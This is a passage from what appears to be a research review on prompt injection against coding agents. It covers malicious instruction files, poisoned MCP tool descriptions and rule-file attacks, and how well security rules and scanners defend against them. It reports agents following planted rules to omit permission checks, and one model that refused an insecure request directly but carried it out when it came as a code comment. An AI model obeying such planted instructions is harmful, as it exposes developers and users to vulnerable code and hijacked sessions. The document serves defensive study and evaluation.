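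How close an instruction is to the code seems to matter less. A preference stored in long-term memory, away from the code, still changed the output, and moving the comment within the Flask file made little difference. But no study has tested this properly by moving the same instruction from a comment to a separate file.

The models may also matter, since those in the agent study are newer and at least one is much larger. Size made no visible difference in the Flask study, but its largest model had only 13 billion parameters. The paper also shows one example in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused an insecure request made directly, then carried it out when it appeared as a comment in a completion task. A single example doesn't give a rate, but it is a reason not to assume that newer models are immune.

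An agent also has more context than a model completing one function. The SecRepoBench tasks come from established projects, where much of the surrounding code already has the checks that the malicious file discouraged. Sun and colleagues found that agents copy secure code as readily as insecure code, so the surrounding code may have influenced the agent more than the file did. This is a guess, since Santos de Moura and colleagues didn't vary the surrounding code.

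The two measurements could also give different results for the same code, as static analysis and exploits often did in CASE-Bench. The Flask detectors count any code that looks dangerous, including weaknesses not requested in the comment. The crashing input tests for only one weakness and misses any others the file may have led the agent to introduce.

Attacks through bug reports also have mixed results. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) studies bug reports altered to make an agent add a vulnerability while fixing the bug. It reports that a rival attack with the same aim almost never succeeded in introducing some weaknesses, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. This is a competitor's account of another team's method, but it suggests that an instruction close to the task doesn't always work either.

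### What the agents said about the file

Claude Code named the malicious file in about two thirds of its final messages, the text a developer reads. In one session, it explained that it had followed an instruction in the project's file to leave out extra checks. It also warned that malformed input could still cause a fault, so a reviewer would have known what to look for in the insecure code.

The two OpenCode agents seldom named the file in the final message but named it much more often in their reasoning, which many developers never open. In its reasoning, DeepSeek called the forceful file an attack in a third of its sessions, but never the milder one. Claude Code never called either file an attack, but its records contain only a summary of its reasoning, so a fair comparison isn't possible.

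In total, the agent called the file an attack in its reasoning in 18 sessions. It named the file in its final message in only four of them. Compared with the run without a file, three of the 18 sessions lost security, two gained it and 13 had the same result.

In one of the losses, DeepSeek identified the file as hostile and decided to disregard it, but still wrote insecure code. It had written secure code when there was no file. It also failed this task with the milder file, which it didn't mention. Qwen failed another task with both versions of the file after describing each as something like a prompt injection.

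There are several possible reasons why recognising the attack didn't protect the code. An agent that rejects the bad advice still has to notice that this particular function needs a check, and add it. At best, an agent that ignores the file writes the code it would have written without it, which is often insecure too. The rejected text also stays in the context and may still influence the model.

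Some of the failures could be chance. Because the files had no measurable effect on average, the experiment can't show how much recognising the attack protects against it. It does show that an agent can recognise the attack and still write insecure code, so developers can't treat recognition as a sign that the code is safe. Claude Code's explanation is still useful to a reviewer, although naming the file doesn't prove that the file influenced the code.

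Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend that vendors make agents name, in the final message, every instruction file that shaped a patch and report any suspicions they had about it. This seems easy and worthwhile. In those 18 sessions, the agent had already expressed suspicion in its reasoning, but in most of them the final message didn't name the file.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

An attacker who runs an MCP server can also put instructions in a tool's description. This is called tool poisoning, a term that *MCPTox* (2025) traces to the security company Invariant Labs. The attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool.

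Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested four applications that connect to MCP servers: Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop. The attacker controlled only the tool descriptions on one server. Those descriptions could influence which tool the model chose and what arguments it passed, and could lead to operations such as reading a credentials file. The applications carried out the calls without independently checking them. Li and Gao ran each combination of application and model five times to see whether the attack was possible, and don't claim to have measured how often it would succeed.

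These studies examine harm to data and computers. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) tested four kinds of attack through tool descriptions: reading sensitive files, logging tool use, creating phishing links and running code remotely. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists data leakage and unauthorised privileges as the consequences of tool poisoning. None of these experiments tested whether the agent then wrote less secure code.

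A tool description could in principle contain a planted rule about how to write code, since nothing in the protocol prevents it. The effect would probably resemble that of a malicious instruction file, but that effect is still uncertain.

The risk may be greater when the agent writes programs that call the tools, because a tool's output can then go straight into code that runs. In February 2026, Felendler and colleagues knew of no benchmark that tested agents against attacks on this design.

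### Theft, commands and insecure code in practice

Most other research on planted instructions also measures what the agent does on the computer. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in rule files for Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The editors, which used 2025 models and had permission to run commands without asking, ran unauthorised commands in 41% to 84% of cases. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) tested skill files, which package instructions for a particular kind of task, and counted the runs in which an agent executed a harmful command or meant to. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages took over Codex in 23.3% of 30 cases and Claude Code in 16.7%. These rates all describe hijacked sessions, so they can't be used to estimate how often a planted rule would lead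 an agent to write an insecure endpoint.

Vendors have acknowledged flaws that expose developers to this kind of attack. Liu and colleagues name two, CVE-2025-65099 in Claude Code and CVE-2025-62222 in Copilot, and say that attackers could run commands on the developer's machine even before the tool asked whether to trust the project. These acknowledgements show only that an attack was possible, not that anyone carried one out.

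Liu and colleagues go further and state, citing two earlier reports, that people are already poisoning rule files and MCP configuration files to make agents write insecure code or take harmful actions. Only the first of these harms is a weakness in the code.

Careless instructions are easier to find than malicious ones. Chen and colleagues searched GitHub for text that combined a stated preference, a way to switch off certificate checks and a mention of debugging or testing, and got about 24,300 results. They warn that this isn't an estimate of how common the problem is, because the results can include duplicates and irrelevant matches. An agent that reads such a file can't reliably tell whether the instruction is a rule or was only meant as a temporary convenience.

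Known incidents are probably a poor guide to how often planted instructions produce insecure code. Stolen credentials and strange commands can leave traces in network records and logs, but a missing ownership check looks like an ordinary mistake, and the company may not discover it for years. By then, nobody could tell whether a planted rule had caused it without a record of what was in the agent's context when it wrote the code.

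## Do written security rules make the code safer?

If a planted rule can discourage permission checks, a project's own developers could use the same file to ask for them. Few instruction files mention security, however. In experiments, written security rules usually make a larger share of the working code secure. But less of the code often works, so the secure pass rate (the share of all code that both works and is secure) rises by less, and sometimes doesn't rise at all.

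### Four kinds of rule

The developers at the invoicing company could write very different rules that would all apply to the export endpoint.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder | Follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. | That the main risk here is customers reading one another's invoices |
| Rule for one weakness class | Check the user's permission before returning any record. | Who has permission, and how this project checks it |
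| Project-specific policy | Customers may export only their own account's invoices. Call `require_invoice_access` before the query. | Where to put the call |
| Packaged rule set | Dozens of rules on passwords, encryption, logging and so on, including one to deny access by default | Which rules apply, and who has permission |

Most published guidance consists of generic reminders, rules for classes of weakness and packaged rule sets, because an outside organisation can't know project-specific details such as who may export an invoice.

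### What the published guides recommend

A guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025), an industry group, advises developers to keep security instructions for coding assistants concise, specific and actionable, and states that such instructions lead to fewer vulnerabilities in practice. Balter and Wheeler (2025) say in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* that such instructions help because models learn from a lot of insecure code and the quality of the result depends heavily on the request. The Stack reports that the guide doesn't generally recommend telling a model to act as a security expert, although this is common advice in other fields.

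Project CodeGuard (unrelated to the CodeGuarder retrieval method) is a set of rules packaged with programs that translate them into the formats of different coding agents. In its launch post, Cisco lists problems the rules aim to prevent, including missing input validation, passwords written into the code and outdated encryption. Cisco released the project in October 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). It has since donated the project to the coalition, as announced in OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026).

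OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities, publishes the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* for people who use agents. The cheat sheet treats instruction files as security-critical configuration and recommends that people write the tests for permissions and other security-critical code themselves.

All of this is sensible, but expert advice doesn't show how much an agent's code improves when it has such rules in its context.

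### A one-sentence reminder

*BaxBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which models write 28 small web backends in each of 14 frameworks. It runs functional tests and real exploits against the code. One of its three prompts doesn't mention security, one gives a generic reminder, and one names the weaknesses the exploits will test. The original study tested models that are now old, and only the reasoning models gained clearly from the generic reminder.

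There are newer figures in von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, which describes a system that writes tests and exploits automatically. The researchers used it to create AutoBaxBench and to write a stricter set of tests for the BaxBench tasks. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BaxBench:

| Tests | No reminder: works | No reminder: works and secure | Reminder: works | Reminder: works and secure |
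|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench's own | 81% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| AutoBaxBuilder's | 81% | 44% | 78% | 54% |

On both sets of tests, the secure pass rate is 10 points higher with the reminder, and the share of working code is 1 to 3 points lower. These differences are only a rough estimate of the reminder's effect, because the results with and without it come from separate experiments that may have differed in other ways.

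Von Arx and colleagues also ran the model in Claude Code and, instead of giving it the one-sentence reminder, told it to write its own tests for correctness and security. On BaxBench's own tests, 54% of the programs were correct and secure, 16 points fewer than with the reminder. GPT-5 in Codex did better with this instruction than with the reminder (59% against 52%), because many more of its programs worked. The harness changed along with the instruction, so the results don't show which caused the differences. They suggest, though, that asking an agent to test its own security doesn't replace other guidance.

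A security reminder added only 1.3 points in CASE-Bench, while a similar hint substantially improved the AutoBaxBench backends in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. This may be because a new backend mostly needs standard defences that the model can already write, while a function in an existing project often needs a safeguard that the model has to find.

### Naming the weakness

A rule for one weakness class gives the model more information than a general security reminder. The BaxBench prompt that names the weaknesses is an extreme case, since no developer would know exactly what an attacker will try. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites published results in which this prompt raised the secure pass rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 56.1% to 68.6%.

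Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, found a smaller gain in real repositories. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 feature requests from Python projects. In every case, human developers had first written the feature with a vulnerability. The average solution changes 175 lines, compared with about ten in CASE-Bench. The researchers gave SWE-agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, three kinds of security instruction:

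| Instruction | Works | Works and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| List the likely CWE classes, then write the code | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Avoid the CWE class that the task tests | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

The more specific instructions yielded five or six additional secure solutions out of 186, which could be chance. Every condition included some security instruction, so the experiment can't show what the generic reminder adds.

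When the agent listed the risks itself, it named an average of 7.2 classes per task, although the typical task tested only one. Even for tasks it solved securely, it missed a third of the right classes. The list still seems to have made the agent more cautious. Insecure solutions became secure more often, but some solutions that had been correct and secure stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent concentrated on security and neglected functional requirements or unusual cases.

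In one of the failures with the generic reminder, the agent had to write the function that checks a password in Django, a web framework. In the secure version, the check takes about as long for an account without a usable password as for any other. The agent's version returned immediately for such accounts, so an attacker could use the response time to find out which usernames exist. Most developers wouldn't think of this from a reminder about best practices either.

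Claude 4 Sonnet is from 2025, but newer agents also score much higher on function than on security. In the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which has entries up to at least April 2026, the best functional score is 84.9% and the best security score is 24%. The benchmark comes from Endor Labs, which sells security tools.

### A packaged set of requirements

Farinha tested a setup closer to a packaged rule set, in which the agent sends its task text to an MCP server. The server matches terms in the text to areas such as input validation and returns the security requirements for those areas. The requirements contain no code, and many are only an identifier and a short name. Farinha designed the server and wrote the manual that the requirements come from.

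The experiments used Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on short Python tasks from the DualGauge benchmark and on BaxBench backends in FastAPI and Flask. In another BaxBench experiment, Opus 4.5 wrote each program in a single response, with the requirements in its prompt.

| Test | Condition | Works | Works and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualGauge, 59 tasks | No rules | 25 | 12 | 48% |
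| | Requirements | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| BaxBench, single response, 28 tasks | No rules | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| | Requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| | Weaknesses named | 27 | 23 | 85% |
| BaxBench, agent with FastAPI, 28 tasks | No rules | 23 | 16 | 70% |
| | Requirements | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| | Weaknesses named | 22 | 20 | 91% |
| BaxBench, agent with Flask, 28 tasks | No rules | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| | Requirements | 19 | 16 | 84% |
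| | Weaknesses named | 18 | 15 | 83% |

In all four tests, the requirements raised the share of working programs that were secure, but five fewer programs worked. The number of programs that were both correct and secure rose by six on DualGauge and by one in the single-response test, but fell by one and by two in the other tests. None of these changes was statistically significant. The DualGauge gain had a p-value of 0.109 and appeared only after Farinha repaired a fault in the benchmark's test runner that had stopped 22 of the programs from starting.

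In Farinha's main result, the share of DualGauge tasks passing every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. The difference is significant, but the figure includes code that doesn't work. In two tasks, the code didn't run under the tests, but the language model judging it still passed it on security.

The experiments also left out BaxBench's generic reminder. They therefore can't show whether the requirements did better than a single sentence would have.

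Cisco ran a larger test of Project CodeGuard, with 2,717 prompts and 5,434 generated programs in nine languages. Access to the rules cut static analysis findings from 415 to 264, a drop of 36%. But such findings are weaker evidence than exploits, as the comparison in CASE-Bench showed, and a lower count doesn't show that the code still works.

### When the code becomes too strict

Of the six tasks that Farinha's requirements broke in the single-response test, two had ordinary coding errors. In the other four, the code was stricter than the task required:

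- It refused to start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplied.
- It required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used a shorter one.
- It rejected a request that didn't state its content type.
- It rejected a login request with an unexpected extra field.

The last case shows how a sensible rule can lock out legitimate users. One requirement was to reject unknown fields. The benchmark's login form has two fields, email and password, but its test also sent the user's name. The program rejected the request, so a user with the right password couldn't log in. An exploit that needed to log in failed for the same reason, so the benchmark produced no verdict on the program's security. The number of tasks without a full security verdict rose from five to ten, out of 28.

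Some of these may not be failures, since many companies would want the longer passwords. When Farinha replaced the test values with ones that follow published standards, the requirements did slightly better than no rules with FastAPI and no better or worse with Flask. Farinha devised this check after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the original comparison.

The tests can miss both benefits and costs. In the single-response test, 16 of the 28 programs written with the requirements limited request rates or resource use, while none of those written without them did. These limits could stop some attacks that the exploits didn't cover. But 21 programs also turned off their interface documentation, although nobody had asked for this and a developer might want the documentation back.

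At the invoicing company, a phone app might send an extra field with each export request. An endpoint that rejects unknown fields would resist some attacks but would also stop working for everyone who uses the app. The developers can catch this only by testing the endpoint with requests from real customers.

### The rule that only the project can supply

A packaged rule set can help only with the weaknesses it covers. In one BaxBench task, an attacker could overload the program with a slow search pattern. The server returned 41 requirements, none of which mentioned this problem, and the exploit worked on the resulting program. When the prompt named the weakness, the resulting program resisted the exploit.

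A longer rule set could fix that omission, because slow search patterns are dangerous in any project. But the right permission check depends on the company's policy. Suppose a rule tells the agent to check that the user may export an invoice. The agent could allow anyone who is logged in, only administrators, only the customer named on the invoice, or also that customer's accountant. Each of these checks follows the rule, even if it violates the policy. Models given general security advice made this kind of mistake in the OpenEMR task.

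The agent may be able to work out the policy from the repository, but only if it finds the relevant code. A rule could help by naming the function that enforces the policy, as in the `require_invoice_access` example. This is probably better than copying the whole policy into AGENTS.md, because the copy could fall out of date when the function changes. For parts of the project that the file doesn't cover, a general instruction to look for existing permission checks before writing an endpoint might also help, because the agents in CASE-Bench rarely searched for security code.

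### Is a rules file worth writing?

A short file takes little effort to write, and the harness gives the same text to every developer's agent. The file may also make the code easier to review. In Farinha's single-response test, 27 of the 28 programs written with the requirements had comments that cited them by identifier. Of the citations to identifiers that corresponded to a single safeguard, 95% were in a file that contained that safeguard. A reviewer could use such comments to find the code for each rule, but would still have to check that it works. The comments can also mislead. In two of 371 verdicts on DualGauge, the judge gave a cited identifier as its reason for passing the code.

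Loading a rule doesn't ensure that the agent follows it, as Tsuchida and colleagues found with their marker comment. The agent may also not read all of a long set of rules. The answer from Farinha's server was so long that in most sessions the agent received it as a saved file and read only part of it.

There is also little direct evidence about instruction files. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* tested a 278-word rules file under a plan fixed in advance, but its author says the test couldn't show whether the file had an effect. Sun and colleagues put their security hint in the prompt rather than in a file, and Farinha supplied requirements through an MCP server or in the prompt.

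Even so, a short file with the project's own policies seems worth having, since it gives the agent information it might otherwise miss. A large general rule set is harder to justify, because it may break working code and nobody has shown that it works better than a one-sentence reminder.

A trial could settle much of this by giving the same agent the same tasks with five versions of AGENTS.md:

- ordinary project guidance with no security rules
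- the same guidance plus irrelevant text as long as the packaged rule set
- the same guidance plus a generic reminder
- the same guidance plus a packaged rule set
- the same guidance plus the project's own security policies

The developer's request would never mention security. Some tasks should need a safeguard specific to the project, and others should need none, to show whether the rules make harmless code too strict. Shen and colleagues' SecRepoBench could supply some C and C++ tasks, but web tasks that depend on permissions would also be needed. Someone who hasn't seen the rules should write the functional tests, which should include unusual but legitimate requests.

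The trial would also have to be much larger than Farinha's. Suppose two versions of the file give different results on a quarter of the tasks, and one version has a secure pass rate 10 points higher. With one run per task, a study would need about 200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point difference at the 5% level. Detecting a 5-point difference would take nearly 800 tasks.

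## Can these inputs be checked before they shape the code?

A good security rule doesn't remove a bad one elsewhere in the context, so the invoicing company could also check its instruction files and tool descriptions before an agent reads them. The problems a check can find depend on the material it examines.

| What the check sees | What it can find | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | Suspicious instructions, contradictions, excessive length | Whether the text is true or its advice is safe |
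| The text and the tool's code | Descriptions that don't match the code, vulnerable code | Whether a remote server runs that code |
| The approved and the current version | Any change since approval | Whether the approved version was safe |
| Behaviour in a test run | What the tool or agent did in that run | What it will do in other conditions |

Many scanners read only the text, which takes few resources and needs no access to the server. There is little independent evidence on how many malicious descriptions they catch, and the one outside measurement here is poor.

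### Scanning tool descriptions

The simplest scanners search for suspicious words. Li and Gao built such a search into MCPInspect, a program that examines an MCP server before a developer connects to it. The program flags any tool description that combines words typical of an attempt to override earlier instructions, or that contains a label designed to catch the model's attention. Li and Gao applied it to servers that four public registries listed in mid-2025.

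MCPInspect flagged 18 servers, six of them on the registry mcp.so. Four of those six were demonstrations of the attack. The other two had descriptions with instructions for the model to call a second tool by name, which can go wrong when two servers offer tools with the same name. Li and Gao didn't classify any of the six as an attack on real users.

Judging by the paper's percentages, MCPInspect extracted tools from about 31,000 servers and flagged roughly six in 10,000. Malicious descriptions may have been rare in these registries, or the word list may have missed most of them. Li and Gao didn't measure recall, the share of malicious descriptions that the check finds. They report a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 90.24%, but they measured it on 41 servers flagged for vulnerable code, not on servers flagged for their descriptions.

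A trained classifier can assess the whole description instead. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) found that no single feature marks a description as malicious, because that depends on the overall context. The researchers had expected machine learning to supplement rule-based checks, but concluded that their models did so much better that the rules added nothing. They were testing their own models, so this result needs an independent check. They also tried their scanner on skill files. It had some success, but would need training data from such files to work well.

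Other scanners combine methods. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate system with almost the same name, MCP-Guard, which works in three stages. It first matches known patterns, then applies a neural network trained on MCP threats. Finally, a language model handles only the cases that remain uncertain, which saves money because it is the most expensive stage. *MCPGuard* itself is a survey, despite its subtitle about automatic detection, and reports no accuracy figures of its own.

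*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports an independent test of Cisco's MCP scanner, which companies can use today. The scanner ran offline, with all ten of its bundled rule sets, on tampered and clean servers. It flagged 15.9% of the tampered cases and 16.3% of the clean ones, so an alarm did not indicate whether someone had tampered with the server.

This result is a reason not to rely on the bundled rules alone, but three things limit what it shows about the scanner. Some of the tampering changed only the server's code, which no scanner of descriptions could have detected. The offline mode also leaves out much of the product, which can use a language model and Cisco's own security service. Finally, the comparison comes from developers of competing detectors.

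### Coverage is not accuracy

Several papers compare scanners by listing the threats each one addresses. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks by the part of the system that should stop them first, such as the registry, the harness or the server, and marks which of 13 defences cover each attack. Many of the defences examine tools and their descriptions, but few protect the network connection or the harness's decisions about which calls to run.

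Rostamzadeh and colleagues count a defence as covering an attack if its design could reasonably detect, block or limit that attack, whatever its measured accuracy. They count Cisco's scanner as covering poisoned tool descriptions, although its offline rules did no better than chance in the kernel-evidence study. Their list of attacks has no separate entry for a description that leads an agent to write vulnerable code.

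*MCP-38* (2026) uses a different list, with 38 kinds of threat, and finds that five security tools each cover two to four of them. Such tables help spot threats that nobody has tried to address, but a scanner that covers a few categories well may protect a company better than one that covers many badly.

*Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns that even a fully reproducible evaluation of MCP security can report an outcome partly defined by the label on the test case. This would happen, for example, if a test counted every call to a tool labelled "poisoned" as a successful attack, whatever the call did.

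### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a registry has 10,000 tool descriptions, 10 of them malicious. A scanner flags 90% of the malicious ones and 2% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | About 200 | About 9,790 | 9,990 |

Only nine of the 209 alarms, about 4%, are correct. At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend about 35 hours finding nine malicious descriptions. For half the alarms to be correct, the scanner would have to flag fewer than one harmless description in 1,000.

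A clean result is more informative. One description in 1,000 is malicious before the scan, compared with about one in 9,800 among those that pass. This is useful to a developer if the 90% detection rate is true. At the rates measured for Cisco's offline rules, the scanner would find one or two of the ten malicious descriptions in 10,000 and flag about 1,630 harmless ones.

A second check can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another scanner with the same accuracy examined the 209 flagged descriptions, and its errors were independent, it would flag about eight malicious descriptions and four harmless ones. But two programs that read the same text will probably make many of the same mistakes, so checking the server's code is a better second step.

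### What a description reveals about the code

An MCP server's code isn't always available to check. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry and found that 16% offered a remote address but no released package or source repository. Testing such a server can also be impractical. For example, testing one Slack tool that edits user groups requires a paid workspace and a role with permission to manage those groups.

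They built MCPSEC, a program that looks for tools that could pass an outsider's planted instructions to the model. It uses only a tool's name, description and input schema, and assumes that the description is truthful and the server is honest. Suppose the invoicing company has a tool described as returning customers' support tickets. Any server that does this must pass on some text written by customers, however its developers wrote the code.

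In MCPSEC's first stage, a language model proposes where a tool's data could come from and how it might reach the model, and an ordinary program assembles these guesses into complete paths. In the second stage, the language model rates each path on whether the outside text arrives intact, how easily an attacker could write it, whether the output can express an instruction, and whether anything filters it. If a path looks vulnerable, the language model also describes a possible attack.

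The researchers tried MCPSEC on 177 tools from 20 popular servers. They tested the tools under controlled conditions and confirmed that 95 were vulnerable. MCPSEC had flagged 94 of those, a recall of 98.9%, but it flagged 143 tools in total, or 81% of the sample, and flagging every tool would have given a recall of 100%.

MCPSEC's precision is unknown because the other 82 tools aren't known to be safe. Some couldn't be tested ethically or practically, and for others the researchers couldn't rule out a vulnerability. At least 66% of MCPSEC's alarms were correct (94 of 143), and the true figure could be much higher. A simpler agent using the same language model, GPT-5.4, flagged 98 tools and found 81 of the 95 confirmed vulnerabilities. MCPSEC flagged 45 more tools than the simpler agent and found 13 more confirmed vulnerabilities.

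Two or more of the researchers then examined each of the 143 flagged tools with increasing amounts of evidence:

| Evidence | Result for the 143 flagged tools |
|---|---|
| Description only | 85.3% of the proposed attacks were plausible |
| Source code as well | 73.4% were plausible, 2.1% partly plausible and 24.5% implausible |
| Test runs as well | 72.7% of tools passed on outside content in a form that could carry an instruction |

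Given the source code, 35 of the proposed attacks were implausible and three were only partly plausible. In 24 of these 38 cases, the tool discarded most of the outside text and returned something like an identifier, a count or a status code. In 22, it summarised or reformatted the text enough to disrupt an instruction. MCPSEC had the wrong data source in nine cases, and the tool filtered the text effectively in six. Some cases fall into more than one of these groups.

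These mistakes are understandable because a description usually states what a tool does but not exactly what it returns. "Returns a customer's open tickets" could mean that the company's ticket tool returns the full text of each ticket or only a list of ticket numbers. Only the full text could carry a stranger's instruction into the context.

A flagged tool also isn't necessarily faulty, since a tool that reads web pages or bug reports is meant to pass on outside text. Such an analysis costs an average of $1.65 per server and is probably most useful for listing the places where untrusted text enters the context, so that a developer can examine them.

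### Comparing the text with the code, and running it

MCPSEC relies on descriptions being truthful, so it can't catch a false one. Catching one requires comparing the description with the tool's code. A company could use a language model to do this for each new server, as Wang, Li and colleagues did in their study of faulty descriptions, and have someone examine the mismatches. A match wouldn't show that the tool is safe, because a description can accurately describe a dangerous function.

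Scanners of server code are much more accurate for some kinds of problem than for others. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of how MCP servers change without notice, checked 294 of its own scanner's findings by hand, 42 for each of seven kinds of problem. Overall, 56% were correct. For kinds of problem visible in a short piece of text, such as a dependency with no fixed version, 79% to 93% were correct. For those that depended on how the program later used a value, such as whether it reached a command line, 17% to 24% were correct.

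The 56% figure gives each kind of problem equal weight, so it isn't the precision a developer would see across all alarms. The labellers also counted undecidable cases as false alarms, which lowers the figure somewhat. Even so, precision differs enough between kinds of problem that a developer can mostly trust an alarm about a missing version number but has to investigate one about a dangerous command.

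Running the server can settle some of these cases. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a program that traces how untrusted input could reach a dangerous operation in the code, then runs the server to see whether a test value gets there. In its developers' own comparison on 260 servers, the program raised no false alarms on the servers with no known flaws of this kind. A rival scanner often mistook ordinary abilities, such as reading files, for signs of an attack. The program looks for vulnerable code, so it would miss a misleading description if the code behind it were harmless.

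Monitoring a running agent is harder, because normal work can look suspicious. The kernel-evidence study also tested general-purpose rules for spotting attacks in a record of a program's requests to the operating system. The rules were written for servers, and Claude Code's ordinary behaviour triggered them, so they raised an alarm in every session, tampered or clean. The underlying scores separated tampered from clean sessions only slightly better than chance, so a stricter alarm threshold would not have helped much.

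A company can also test a change to an instruction file by giving an agent a few tasks that need a permission check, using both the old and new versions of AGENTS.md, and running exploits against the resulting code. With 20 runs per version, a fall in secure results from 80% to 20% would be obvious, but a fall from 80% to 70% could not be told from chance. Such a test could catch a rule that reliably disables a safeguard, but only for the kinds of task it includes.

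### Faults in AGENTS.md files

Checks on instruction files have mostly looked for poor writing rather than malicious content. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) used advice from 14 online articles to define six faults, then looked for them in the AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md files of 100 popular projects. Two of the checks count lines or commits. For the other four, the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read each file, and one of the researchers reviewed everything it flagged.

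| Fault | Files flagged | Confirmed | Precision, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats style rules that other tools already enforce | 62 | 58 | 93% |
| Bloat: 200 lines or more | 42 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Includes instructions that only a few tasks need | 35 | 29 | 82% |
| Conflicting instructions | 28 | 16 | 57% |
| Not changed since its first commit | 24 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
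| Blind reference: cites a document without explaining its purpose | 16 | 14 | 87% |

The paper reports 207 faults in total, with at least one in 91 of the 100 files. The total includes the 24 that the manual review rejected, so both figures may be too high. They may also be too low, because the researchers didn't search the unflagged files for faults the model had missed. For the same reason, there is no recall figure for any of the four detectors.

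Conflicting instructions are probably the most harmful of these faults, and the hardest to detect. In one confirmed case, a file had an instruction to put new components in one folder, and its later step-by-step instructions gave a different one. But many apparent conflicts are only a general rule and an exception to it, which may be why 12 of the 28 alarms were false.

Whether a reference is blind is more a matter of judgement. One confirmed example mentions a planned plugin system and tells the agent to see a document for details. Dos Santos and colleagues object that the file doesn't explain what the document contains, but a reader could reasonably guess its contents.

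The 200-line limit comes from Anthropic's advice for CLAUDE.md files. The rule has no error rate because the researchers defined bloat by line count, which is also what the rule measures. It treats all the flagged files alike, though they ranged from 216 to 1,477 lines, and it would pass a 199-line file in which every line was useless. The evidence that long files make agents less likely to follow instructions is mixed, so the count is best used as a prompt to look for material that could go elsewhere.

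### Faults in skill files

An agent loads a skill file, usually named SKILL.md, only when a task calls for it. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) gathered advice on writing skill files from 29 online sources and used it to derive a list of 26 faults. Simple scripts can find five of these, including names that are too long. They used a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to look for the other 21.

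On 53 files that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, the model had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.78, both weighted averages across the faults. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because many of the faults were very common. One of them, a failure to discourage the agent from skipping steps, was in 52 of the 53 files. If the weights reflect how common each fault was, as is usual, a program that reported every fault in every file would have a precision of about 0.63 and a recall of 1. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would be about 0.75, and the model's was 0.78.

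The detector's errors also differ between faults. The researchers found that 19 of the 53 labelled files offered several tools without recommending one, but the detector found this fault in only 19 of all 238 files in the study. A clean result may therefore be much less reliable for some faults than for others.

According to the detector, only one of the 238 files had no faults, and the average file had 10.5. Most of the faults are omissions, such as no example, no progress tracking or no step for checking the result. Not every skill needs all of these features. A two-line skill for looking up documentation would fail several of the tests and still be adequate.

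Hong and colleagues also followed 142 of the files through their later changes and found that faults rarely disappeared. Developers may not notice the faults, or may not consider them worth fixing. The study didn't test whether removing a fault improves an agent's work.

### A well-formed file can be unsafe

Almost none of these faults concern security. Hong and colleagues class only one of their 26 faults as a security hazard, a certain kind of markup in a skill's description, and they didn't find it in any file. dos Santos and colleagues found advice against putting secret keys in instruction files, but left it out because it isn't specific to coding agents.

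Suppose the invoicing company's AGENTS.md is 60 lines long, has been edited at least once, has no contradictions and explains every document it mentions. One of its rules leaves permission checks to the gateway, a separate program that used to check every request before it reached the service. The company replaced the gateway last year, and the new one doesn't make those checks. The file would still pass every one of dos Santos and colleagues' tests, but an agent that follows it would write an export endpoint that lets customers download one another's invoices.

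The file's wording is fine. The rule became unsafe because something outside the file changed, so a check would have to include the gateway as well. Tidying the file could increase the risk, because agents may follow a clear, direct rule more reliably than one buried among old instructions.

Conversely, a 900-line file that contradicts itself about indentation may waste money without affecting security. Fault detectors are worth running to keep instruction files usable, but a clean report isn't evidence that the guidance is safe.

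### Approving changes

A company can control who changes its instruction files and tool descriptions, and when, instead of trying to recognise bad text. This doesn't require a scanner, but someone has to judge each change.

Teams usually check instruction files through code review. The company keeps AGENTS.md in Git and requires someone to approve each change, ideally a person who understands the project's permission rules. Reviewers could then ask why a new rule removes a check. They can still miss a rule that affects only certain code, and they never see private files such as CLAUDE.local.md.

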